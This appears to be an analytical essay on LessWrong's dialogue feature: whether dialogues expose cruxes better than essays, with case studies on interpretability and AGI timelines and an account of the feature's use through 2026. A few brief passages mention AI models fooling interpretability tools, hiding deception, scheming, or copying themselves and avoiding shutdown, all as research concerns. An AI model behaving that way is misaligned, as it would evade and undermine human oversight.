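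Interviews can also collect opinions that people seldom write down. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts about overall strategy, because many of the field's ideas existed only in people's heads and lunchtime conversations. The interviewer could include people who would never have started a dialogue, but avoided the details of technical and philosophical arguments, which are what Max H and his readers disagreed about. The interviewees also all came from within AI safety, so the interviews left out the same sceptics.

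Habryka had listed five other topics in the partner-finding thread. One was whether there is much substance to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more capable. He suspected that the policy was meant to placate critics. Many people could have debated the text with him, but only Anthropic could say what it intended to commit to. Another topic was how a community can share evidence about people's character, which also comes up in his dialogue with kave.

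He also wanted to discuss Quintin Pope's critiques of the comparison between AI training and evolution. Pope had already explained his views in an interview with Filan (2023), four months before LessWrong released the feature. One question in the interview was whether a superhuman AI would ruthlessly pursue a single coherent goal or have a mixture of desires that different situations bring out. Max H and his readers debated much the same question, but Pope did not take part.

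## Whether dialogues stated cruxes more sharply than essays and comments

No published study seems to compare how clearly people state their disagreements in LessWrong's dialogues, essays and comment threads. The closest evidence comes from a few people who argued about the same question in more than one format, from users' own reports, and from research on other kinds of conversation.

### Segerie's essay and his debate with Bushnaq

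Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* on 17 August 2023, five weeks before he debated Bushnaq. The essay takes about half an hour to read. He began by criticising a list of ways interpretability might reduce AI risk, such as helping people predict future systems or audit models for deception. He warned readers that he had preferred to make his claims too strong rather than hedge every statement, because he wanted them to disagree and discuss precise points.

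One of Segerie's more definite claims in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* was that interpretability "has shown little utility ex-ante or for predictive capacity". A researcher could answer this by correctly predicting something about a model's behaviour from its internals. But the claim appears in a list of "less important disagreements", so a successful prediction might not have changed his mind about much. He also worried that interpretability could help companies build more capable AI, and success would strengthen that worry.

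In the comments, Richard Ngo called this "very much the wrong type of reasoning" about new science, because people can hardly imagine what a big breakthrough will make possible until it happens. The field's record was therefore not a crux for him. His claim is hard to check, since supporters of any disappointing field can say its breakthrough is still to come.

Another commenter made a sharper objection. Segerie had argued that interpretability is useful for capabilities as well as safety, and that training an AI against interpretability tools partly trains it to fool them. The commenter replied that both points seem to apply to any technique for building aligned models, and that Segerie should have called his essay an argument against alignment research in general. Segerie could have refuted this by naming one technique that avoids both problems. A different exchange in *Against Almost Every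 Theory of Impact of Interpretability* made less progress. Segerie pointed to his list of alternatives, and his critic answered that he hadn't argued that they were valuable.

Segerie and Bushnaq argued opposite sides of the debate but identified the same weak point, which was whether people could understand a trained network's short description. Neither the essay nor these comments produced such agreement. Bushnaq had called part of this step an "additional leap of faith" and had proposed a way to test it. But the debate covered far fewer of the reasons for doing interpretability than the essay did.

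When Segerie later reviewed his essay, he was still happy to have written it but thought some of its claims had become incorrect. He had grown more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering, a set of techniques for reading and steering a model through its internal activity. He seems to have changed his views more because of research results than because of either format.

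### Kokotajlo and Erdil in three formats

Erdil's later essay for Epoch AI contains a more precise forecast than most of what he said in the 2023 dialogue. On the full automation of remote work within ten years, he wrote, "I would only give this outcome around 30% chance." He found it plausible because a straightforward extrapolation of revenue growth predicts it if growth does not slow. A commenter on LessWrong gave the same outcome 65 to 70 percent. Their odds differed by a factor of 4 to 5.5, but these numbers do not explain why they disagreed.

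The commenters tried to explain Erdil's view without him. One thought it implied that technology would advance at nearly the same pace if everybody's brain ran 50 times slower, and suspected that he would accept this. Another found that position too strange to attribute to him, quoted several passages from the essay, and concluded that Erdil did not expect AIs to be much faster or smarter than people when they first automate remote work. The two agreed that speculating about views they didn't fully understand was not very productive. In the dialogue, Cotra asked Erdil about a forecast that puzzled her, and he explained it within a few turns.

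Several readers of the essay agreed that a likely crux was the possibility of a "software-only singularity", a rapid acceleration in which AIs improve themselves through better algorithms while the amount of computing hardware stays the same. Erdil thinks this is unlikely. The readers did not agree on an observation that would settle the question, and some went on to discuss a different route to rapid growth.

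This route involved biological robots assembled from insect-like creatures that double in number every two days. Its proposer calculated that one gram of them could become a billion tonnes in 100 days, which is right, since 50 doublings multiply the mass by about 10^15. A sceptic suggested that the crux was whether AIs could simulate whole organisms accurately without many physical experiments, and the proposer agreed. A third commenter gave a more than 90 percent chance that people could build such robots faster and more cheaply than ordinary ones within 100 to 200 years, if the population kept growing and nobody enforced regulations. Strangers in a comment thread had found a fairly specific shared crux and partly quantified it, although it was far from anything Erdil had written about.

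In the dialogue that Habryka facilitated, Erdil's sharpest statement was his answer about an AI that learns an unfamiliar kind of video game in an hour: "I would probably update substantially towards agreeing with you." The event and date were definite, but he didn't say how much he would update. His better crux with Kokotajlo, about AI engineers, came from their conversation over dinner, not the dialogue.

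| Claim | Where people made it | Specific | Shared | Checkable | Quantified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability has had little predictive use | Segerie's essay | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Segerie's objections apply to all methods of building aligned AI | Comment on his essay | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| People could understand a network's short description | Segerie and Bushnaq's debate | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
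| AI can accelerate rapidly through software alone | Comments on Erdil's essay | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| An AI learns an unfamiliar kind of game in an hour | Dialogue | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| AI can do the work of Kokotajlo's engineers | Dinner, then a comment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The conversations do somewhat better on the second test, as one would expect when people can ask each other what would change their minds, but they do no better on the fourth.

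Comments caught errors and vague points in the dialogue. One reader estimated that an AI trained with 300 times as much computing power as GPT-4 would also cost 300 times as much to run. Kokotajlo replied that developers would split the increase between more training data and a larger model, roughly 20 times one and 15 times the other, so running it might cost about $15 an hour instead of $200. Another reader asked why he expected four years between the automation of remote jobs and a thousandfold rise in energy use. He called this a "good catch" and separated four events that the dialogue had not clearly distinguished: AI being able to do nearly all remote work, being able to overpower humanity, being able to do nearly all work, and actually doing it. A third reader offered to bet $100 at 10:1 odds that energy use would not grow a hundredfold by the end of 2028.

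But people can leave a comment thread more easily than a scheduled conversation. When Erdil shortened his forecast to 30 years, Kokotajlo asked him in the comments for his median and 10th-percentile dates for AI that could fully automate AI research. Erdil did not answer in that exchange.

In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a recorded conversation with fellow Epoch researcher Barnett about a year and a half after the dialogue, Erdil gave a reason for his caution that he had not given to Kokotajlo and Cotra. He thinks that if people differ little in an ability, evolution has probably optimised them for it, and it will be harder for AI to match. Computers needed about 100,000 times as much effective computing power to progress from the level of a medium club chess player to that of a world champion, which suggests that evolution never optimised humans for chess. Most people, by contrast,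 can handle objects and carry out simple plans about equally well.

Matthew Barnett, who expected faster progress, suggested assembling IKEA furniture as a reasonable benchmark for general object handling. Erdil also said that AI's success in mathematics had moved him less than the companies' revenue, because few jobs depend mainly on mathematics and automating one input to science leaves many other bottlenecks. He stated his reasons more sharply in this later conversation than in the dialogue, where he had appealed to intuition, though he had also had more time to think.

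### Why two pairs cannot isolate the format

Segerie and Bushnaq spoke in front of an audience, so their debate is a poor stand-in for a dialogue written in LessWrong's editor. Segerie had also had five weeks to learn from comments on his essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. The essay was itself partly a product of conversation, since it thanks fourteen people for feedback, including Neel Nanda, whose list it criticised. Erdil, by contrast, wrote his essay after the dialogue and could draw on what Kokotajlo and Cotra had asked him.

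Habryka also chose forecasters who he knew disagreed and kept asking them about cruxes, while nobody chose or prompted the commenters in this way. Some users, however, wanted partners who already agreed with them about a good deal. When Max H offered to discuss the case for AI risk, he thought a dialogue would work better if the two people did not start too far apart. Such people may find a crux more easily because they have fewer disagreements to search through.

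Choosing the sharpest sentence from each text also favours long texts, because they have more sentences. In a fairer test, researchers would recruit many pairs of people who disagree, give each pair the same amount of time, and randomly assign half the pairs to write dialogues and half to exchange essays. Judges would then score each pair's main claims without knowing which format they came from.

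Researchers could adapt a method from *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast. The paper divides the arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, and traces the disagreement about existential risk mainly to the causal premises. A reader can therefore sometimes identify the point on which two people differ even if they never discussed it with each other, but only those two people can confirm that changing their minds about it would change their conclusions.

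### What users reported

The two users who had argued about dialogues' karma also disagreed about how much work dialogues took. One had found them quicker to write than posts. The other thought they were harder to create, at least when people with different beliefs did them well, and "less pleasant to read", but "often higher value for reaching true beliefs as a group".

Both accounts may be accurate. Two people can type quickly if they are colleagues who share most of their assumptions, but otherwise they must keep working out what the other means. The dialogues that are easiest to write may therefore be the least likely to contain a deep disagreement.

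Other users also saw dialogues as a way to write more quickly. One thought they were a fast way to produce many good public explanations. Another offered to interview or facilitate for anyone who had something to say but did not feel like writing a whole post. These benefits do not depend on finding a crux, since an interviewer can help someone explain a view they both share. A third user had invited friends to write dialogues and found that the lack of branches put some of them off. All these remarks come from people interested enough to comment on the feature's announcement, so they are weak evidence about users who tried a dialogue once and gave up.

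An exchange among alignment researchers on LessWrong offers stronger testimony about changing one's mind. One complained that comment threads seldom change important beliefs and often consist of people "defensively explaining why they aren't idiots". Another replied that this was to be expected, because he had spent years on deceptive alignment and it would be surprising if a short chain of comments easily changed his view. He thought private conversation in person was the only good medium for such subjects, though he preferred LessWrong to Twitter.

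After thinking about it for a year, the first researcher disagreed with this explanation. In early 2022, within two weeks of encountering Quintin Pope's arguments, he had given up an entire view of alignment that he had formed over four years. Most of the evidence that changed his mind had reached him through comment threads in Google Docs. Later that year, he dropped a basic assumption about reinforcement learning in about ten minutes while reading a paper. In early 2023, when an experiment seemed to contradict his theory, he went for a walk and considered abandoning the theory, then discovered he had plotted the data incorrectly. He concluded that people in comment sections work hard to avoid looking wrong.

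His first example, the exchange with Pope, shows that writing back and forth can change an expert's mind about something important. The LessWrong team modelled its dialogue editor on Google Docs, so the example is encouraging for the feature. But he did not have to concede anything in front of the forum's readers, and in his other two examples he had no conversation partner. The exchange is therefore better evidence for writing back and forth than for publishing the result.

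### Experiments on dialogues, essays and overhearers

In *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity*, Zavala and Kuhn (2017) compared writing a dialogue with writing an essay. They gave young adults information about two candidates for mayor of a troubled city. Half wrote an imagined dialogue between supporters of the two candidates, and the other half an essay on the candidates' merits. Everyone then wrote a script for a television advertisement for their preferred candidate.

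In their scripts, people who had written dialogues mentioned more of the city's problems and more of the candidates' proposed actions, linked the two more often, and criticized the proposals more. Both groups had the same final task, so the difference probably came from the preparation. The dialogue task took no more than an hour, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Imagining Dialogue Can Boost Critical Thinking*. In a separate task, some essay writers but no dialogue writers treated knowledge as a set of certain facts that exist apart from human judgement.

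These results suggest that writing a fictional dialogue helps a writer understand both sides, but they can't show whether two real opponents would find out where they disagree. Kuhn called the exercise a possible substitute for genuine discussion, which she thought people should encourage wherever possible.

Arguing with a real partner raises difficulties that arguing with an imagined one avoids. In a later paper, Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner (2024) described how emotional commitment and group identity make people resist other people's ideas, and how encountering those ideas can leave them more certain and more polarised. LessWrong users can react this way too, and when a dialogue is published, each participant also risks disappointing readers.

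Dialogues can be hard for readers to follow because the participants are writing for each other. In a 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark, one person told another how to arrange a set of abstract figures while others listened. The listeners heard every word but made more mistakes than the person being instructed, who could ask what a description meant and show when it was clear enough to continue. The speaker had no way to notice that a listener was lost. Readers of a dialogue are in much the same position, so a crux may be clear to both participants but obscure to everyone else. Unlike the listeners, though, readers can go back over a passage, and on LessWrong they can ask about it in the comments.

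The medium may also matter. The handbook chapter *Discourse and Dialogue* (2018) lists it among the things that shape a conversation, and notes that speakers use gesture, tone of voice and signs of what their partner is paying attention to. In LessWrong's editor, almost the only such cue is seeing the other person type, so the results of experiments on speech may not carry over to these dialogues.

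### How much disagreement a crux explains

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes the experiment closest in subject matter. An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree. The institute had found large differences between AI experts and generalist forecasters in a forecasting tournament it ran in summer 2022. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people to find out why. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent.

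The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their forecasts the most, and gave conditional forecasts for each crux. The Forecasting Research Institute published these forecasts under aliases in *adversarial-collab*, along with its analysis code. This procedure applied the fourth test systematically. The institute could calculate how much a crux was expected to bring the two groups together, rather than take the participants' word that it mattered.

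An invented example shows how such a calculation works. A concerned forecaster gives a crux a one-in-three chance of coming true, and would put the risk at 30 percent if it did and 15 percent if it did not, which averages to 20. A sceptic gives the crux a 10 percent chance, and would put the risk at 1 percent if it came true and zero otherwise, which averages to 0.1. They start 19.9 percentage points apart. If the crux comes true, the distance grows to 29 points, and if it does not, it shrinks to 15. Taking the average of their probabilities for the crux, about 22 percent, the expected distance is

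0.217 × 29 + 0.783 × 15 = 18.0.

Resolving the crux would shift the concerned forecaster's estimate considerably, up or down, but it is expected to remove less than a tenth of the disagreement.

The results were even more modest. One of the best short-term cruxes was whether an organisation that evaluates AI, such as METR, would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the project. Matthews, a journalist who covered it, wrote that massive exposure to new information and opposing opinions had not changed beliefs dramatically. The results also appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), whose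 subtitle refers to the "limits of adversarial collaboration".

The study's participants had organisers, a method for measuring cruxes and two months, but no single question explained much of their disagreement. Two LessWrong users talking for an afternoon would probably explain less of theirs. However, the institute wanted questions that would be resolved by 2030, while the crux in a dialogue can also be an argument or a definition. The sample was small, and the institute had chosen the participants because they disagreed. The study did not include a group that exchanged essays, so it can't show which format is better at finding cruxes.

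Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil said how likely AGI by 2027 would be after each stage of Kokotajlo's scenario, but not how likely they thought the stages were, which this calculation also needs. Their answers still imply upper limits. Erdil gave AGI by 2027 a 6 percent chance at the start and 30 percent after stage 4, so he could not consistently have given stage 4 more than 0.06 / 0.30, or 20 percent. The same calculation gives limits of about 27 percent for Cotra and 56 percent for Kokotajlo. Reaching stage 4 would also have widened the gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's estimates from 44 percentage points to 60, even though both estimates would have risen.

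## How much the feature was used, from launch to 2026

Nearly all the dialogues discussed so far date from the last four months of 2023. People may have stopped writing them after that, or the early ones may be better known than later ones. LessWrong does not seem to have published a monthly count that would settle the question.

Jacob, the LessWrong developer who has posted there as both jacobjacob and Bird Concept, used Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, to open several markets about dialogues. In one, people bet on how many dialogues with at least 20 karma would appear between 6 and 14 September 2023, a month before the public launch. In two others, they bet on how much karma dialogues would earn in October and how many would have more than 200 karma by 1 April 2024. All three have resolved, but the public list of Jacob's markets does not include the answers.

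### Twelve dialogues from 2023

Without a count, the best substitute is a list of dialogues with known dates. The first five rows below come from *Announcing Dialogues*.

| Published in 2023 | Dialogue | LessWrong staff who took part |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 October | Thomas Kwa's year at MIRI | Jacob, Raemon |
| By 12 October | An ecosystem that may be bad for the world | Habryka, kave |
| By 12 October | Interview with Joseph Bloom on choosing alignment over biology | Ruby |
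| By 12 October | How much due diligence is best | RobertM, Ruby |
| By 12 October | Feedback loops and deliberate practice | Jacob, Raemon |
| By 20 October | Elmore and Miles on protest | Jacob |
| Autumn | Max H on the basic case for AI risk | Habryka |
| Autumn | Wentworth's research agenda | Habryka |
| Around early November | Uploading human minds to computers | Jacob |
| November | *AI Timelines* | Habryka |
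| 1 December | The usefulness of mechanistic interpretability | Habryka |
| 2 December | *After Alignment* | None |

The real total for 2023 must be higher than twelve. The team had already run about ten dialogues when it wrote its advice on etiquette, and people at one in-person event wrote six more, though they may not have published them all. The list also leaves out Segerie's debate with Bushnaq, which was a transcript of a spoken event, and the post on the Kelly criterion, which was probably written at the online party.

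The last row comes from LessWrong's "Dialogue (format)" tag. *After Alignment*, by RogerDearnaley and Seth Herd, is the most recent post there with two real people listed as authors. As of late September 2026, the tag included 20 later posts, each with one listed author. Most are fiction or arguments in which one person wrote both sides, although *A Socratic dialogue with my student* may report a real conversation.

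It would be a mistake to conclude that real dialogues ended on 2 December 2023. Users add tags by hand, and they tagged only one of the twelve dialogues in the table. If they tag one dialogue in twelve, the chance that 20 later dialogues would all go untagged is

(11/12)^20 = 0.18.

The tag is an even less complete record than this suggests. *After Alignment* is in the table only because somebody tagged it. None of the other eleven has the tag, and neither does *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* There could easily have been dozens of dialogues in 2024 and 2025 that nobody tagged.

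### Who knew how to start one

A volunteer runs a yearly census of LessWrong's users, and the 2023 edition received 558 responses over 32 days. It opened around the start of December, two weeks after the team released dialogue matching, so it came near the height of the team's promotion of dialogues. Asked which features from a list they already knew how to use, about 20 percent of respondents said they knew how to make a dialogue.

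Only 389 people answered that question, so 20 percent is about 78 people. Anyone who didn't know how to use any of the features had nothing to tick, so they might not be counted among the 389. Those 78 people are 14 percent of everyone who took the census.

A respondent also warned that the question's title contradicted its wording. The title was "Unknown features", but the question asked which features people did know, so anyone skimming might have ticked the wrong ones. The published results have the title "Known features", so the organiser had apparently corrected it by then. If a fraction *e* of respondents did answer in reverse, the observed share would be

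observed share = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e,

where *s* is the share who really knew. With an observed share of 20 percent, *s* is 12.5 percent if one person in ten answered in reverse. The confusing title therefore probably made dialogues look better known than they were.

Many of the people who took the census would never have written a dialogue anyway. Nearly a quarter had no account, and the median karma among those with any to report was 20. A fairer comparison is with the 194 respondents who had written posts. Even if all 78 people who knew how to make a dialogue were in this group, at least 116 of the group either did not know how or did not answer the question.

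When the results came out in early 2024, the "New Dialogue" button was directly below "New Post" in the site's menu, so the team had not hidden the feature. The prediction market *In the 2024 LessWrong survey, what percentage of respondents will know how* cited the 20 percent figure and the team's heavy promotion of dialogues, and took bets on what the next census would find. It gave a 36 percent chance that the next census would drop the question, and spread the rest almost evenly across the ranges from "0–25%" to "75–100%". Only two people traded in it, so these odds are very weak evidence.

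The census had no question about whether respondents had written a dialogue. The share who had must have been smaller than the share who knew how to start one, because writing a dialogue is much harder.

### The team's attention after 2023

Around the time of dialogue matching, a member of the LessWrong team told a user that dialogues had lately been the big focus. The team had recently grown from about four people to six, some of them new to programming. One of these, Jacob, had at first been unable to change the site without close supervision, but with help from AI coding tools and more experienced colleagues, he came to lead the work on matching. Five other people helped him build it, according to *New LessWrong feature*.

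The user had urged the team to behave like a startup, releasing features quickly and watching how people responded. The reply was that it already did, as far as its size allowed. Such a team would probably move on from a feature after a few months if the response was disappointing, and it may never say so. The team called the matching page an experiment at its release, and does not seem to have said publicly what became of it.

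Lightcone's fundraising post from late 2024, which asked for $3 million, gives some idea of its later priorities. The post described Lightcone's achievements and plans at great length, but did not include the 2023 feature among the achievements or the projects it hoped to fund. It did quote Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who said in 2021 that LessWrong had made him more willing to publish "dialogue-style writing", but he was referring to fictional dialogues, including *The Rocket Alignment Problem*.

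One of those projects had a similar purpose, however. Lightcone wanted to put AI tutors on the site that would explain an author's ideas to readers. The author could then read the chats, correct the tutor's mistakes and see what readers had misunderstood, which until then had required teaching people one at a time. A dialogue partner also shows an author what is unclear, but the author has to take part in the conversation.

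A year later, Lightcone named its three biggest coding projects for LessWrong in 2025: rebuilding much of the site's code, which took about eight months of staff time; improving its moderation tools to handle the large number of AI-written submissions; and adding a personalised feed to the front page.

### The 2026 editor

In March 2026 LessWrong replaced the software behind its post editor. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* says that existing posts and drafts stay on the old editor, so unfinished dialogues should still open. The announcement does not mention dialogues, so it is unclear whether users can start new ones.

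It is unclear whether the new software supports new dialogues, which depend on several people writing in one document and suggesting edits to each other's words. When the team first tested the software, it said that most features for writing together should keep working, but that users could not yet suggest edits to some special elements of a post. The team chose the software partly because shared documents in the old editor had sometimes become corrupted, so new dialogues, if they are possible, may be more reliable than the old ones.

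The discussion under *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* is long, but nobody in it seems to have asked about dialogues. This is weak evidence that few people were writing them, since regular users would have had a reason to ask. Most of the comments were about a new rule that authors must put text written or heavily edited by an AI into a labelled block. Several readers complained that they could hardly tell these blocks from ordinary text.

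The new editor also lets authors share a draft with an AI system, which can add text, comment on passages and suggest changes while the author is writing. In 2023, the team gave human partners the same abilities in its dialogue editor. Matching was meant to help authors find a willing partner, which is unnecessary with an AI because it is always available. One user asked how to label an edited summary of a conversation with an AI, and learned that it should go in a block marked as the work of both the user and the AI.

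But the reasoning behind the new policy also supports dialogues between people. According to the announcement, readers care about the beliefs behind the words, and it is awkward when an author is asked why they are so confident of a claim and admits that an AI wrote it. In a dialogue, a partner can ask that question before publication, as Cotra did when one of Erdil's forecasts puzzled her.

### Why people may have stopped

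If people did write fewer dialogues after 2023, one likely reason is that the staff stopped arranging them. Staff took part in eleven of the twelve dialogues in the table. In another of his markets, Jacob asked which Lightcone team member would be responsible for the highest-karma dialogue by 1 December, assuming that it would be a colleague. The table probably exaggerates the staff's share, though, because the team chose the first five examples itself and a dialogue between two little-known users is easy to miss. *After Alignment*, for example, had 17 karma and two comments almost three years after it was published.

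Lightcone's later work shows how much difference organisers can make. In November 2025 it brought 41 writers to its Berkeley venue for a month, on condition that each published something every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, or 28 percent. Their posts averaged 50 karma, compared with about 28 for everyone else's. The programme was for people writing alone, and nobody seems to have tried the same thing with pairs, apart from the two short events in autumn 2023.

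Another likely reason is the effort of coordinating. *New LessWrong feature* identified three hard steps: finding a partner, a topic and a format. If two interested people had a 60 percent chance of getting through each step (an invented figure), they would have only a 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 22 percent chance of starting a dialogue, and they would still have to finish it. Time is also scarce. The median respondent to the 2023 census spent ten minutes a day on LessWrong, so the three hours that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil spent on *AI Timelines* would take up 18 days of that time.

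Fictional dialogues have remained popular, which supports this explanation, because an author can write one without coordinating with anybody. In February 2025 the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes published a "self-dialogue" on whether a certain kind of reward would lead AI systems to scheme against people. It takes 46 minutes to read. Yudkowsky published two long fictional dialogues that autumn, and one of them, *On Fleshling Safety*, had 258 karma by September 2026. Another author published *The Cost of Utopias* on 18 September 2026. Some of these dialogues, including Byrnes's, were about disputed questions in alignment, where a real opponent would have been useful.

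Low karma is a less convincing explanation, because karma seems to depend much more on who is writing, and about what, than on whether they have a partner. A user complained in 2023 that dialogues earned too little karma for the work involved, and the 17 points for *After Alignment* seem to support this. But little-known authors did no better alone, and two of the solo dialogues from the following four months ended up with negative karma. Well-known people got plenty of attention in either form. LessWrong curated *AI Timelines*, and a prediction market gave the dialogue between Elmore and Miles an 83 percent chance of finishing in the top fifty of the LessWrong Review.

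People also had other places to talk. Erdil recorded his later conversation with Barnett, and Nanda explained his change of mind on a podcast. Lightcone's venue, which has many small spaces for conversation, had its busiest year in 2025, but most of what people say there is never published. On LessWrong, one user felt that by September 2025 most of the interesting discussion had moved to short, informal posts, which anyone can write in a few minutes. None of this shows that anyone used these outlets instead of writing a dialogue, and podcasts and small gatherings were already popular before 2023.

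A general decline in activity on LessWrong can explain little of the drop in dialogues after 2024. Many measures of the site's activity peaked in 2023, when ChatGPT and a widely read *TIME* article by Yudkowsky brought in new readers, and fell the next year. But in 2025 the site had almost twice as many visitors as in 2024, and its front page still had plenty of posts and arguments about AI.

The staff's withdrawal and the effort of coordinating seem the best-supported explanations, and the first probably added to the second, since staff had been doing much of the coordinating. The team could test this with a monthly count that separates dialogues with staff from those without. If users wrote few dialogues without staff even in November 2023, when the team was promoting the feature hardest, the effort was probably too great from the start. If they wrote many and stopped a few months later,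 the loss of promotion and help would be a better explanation.
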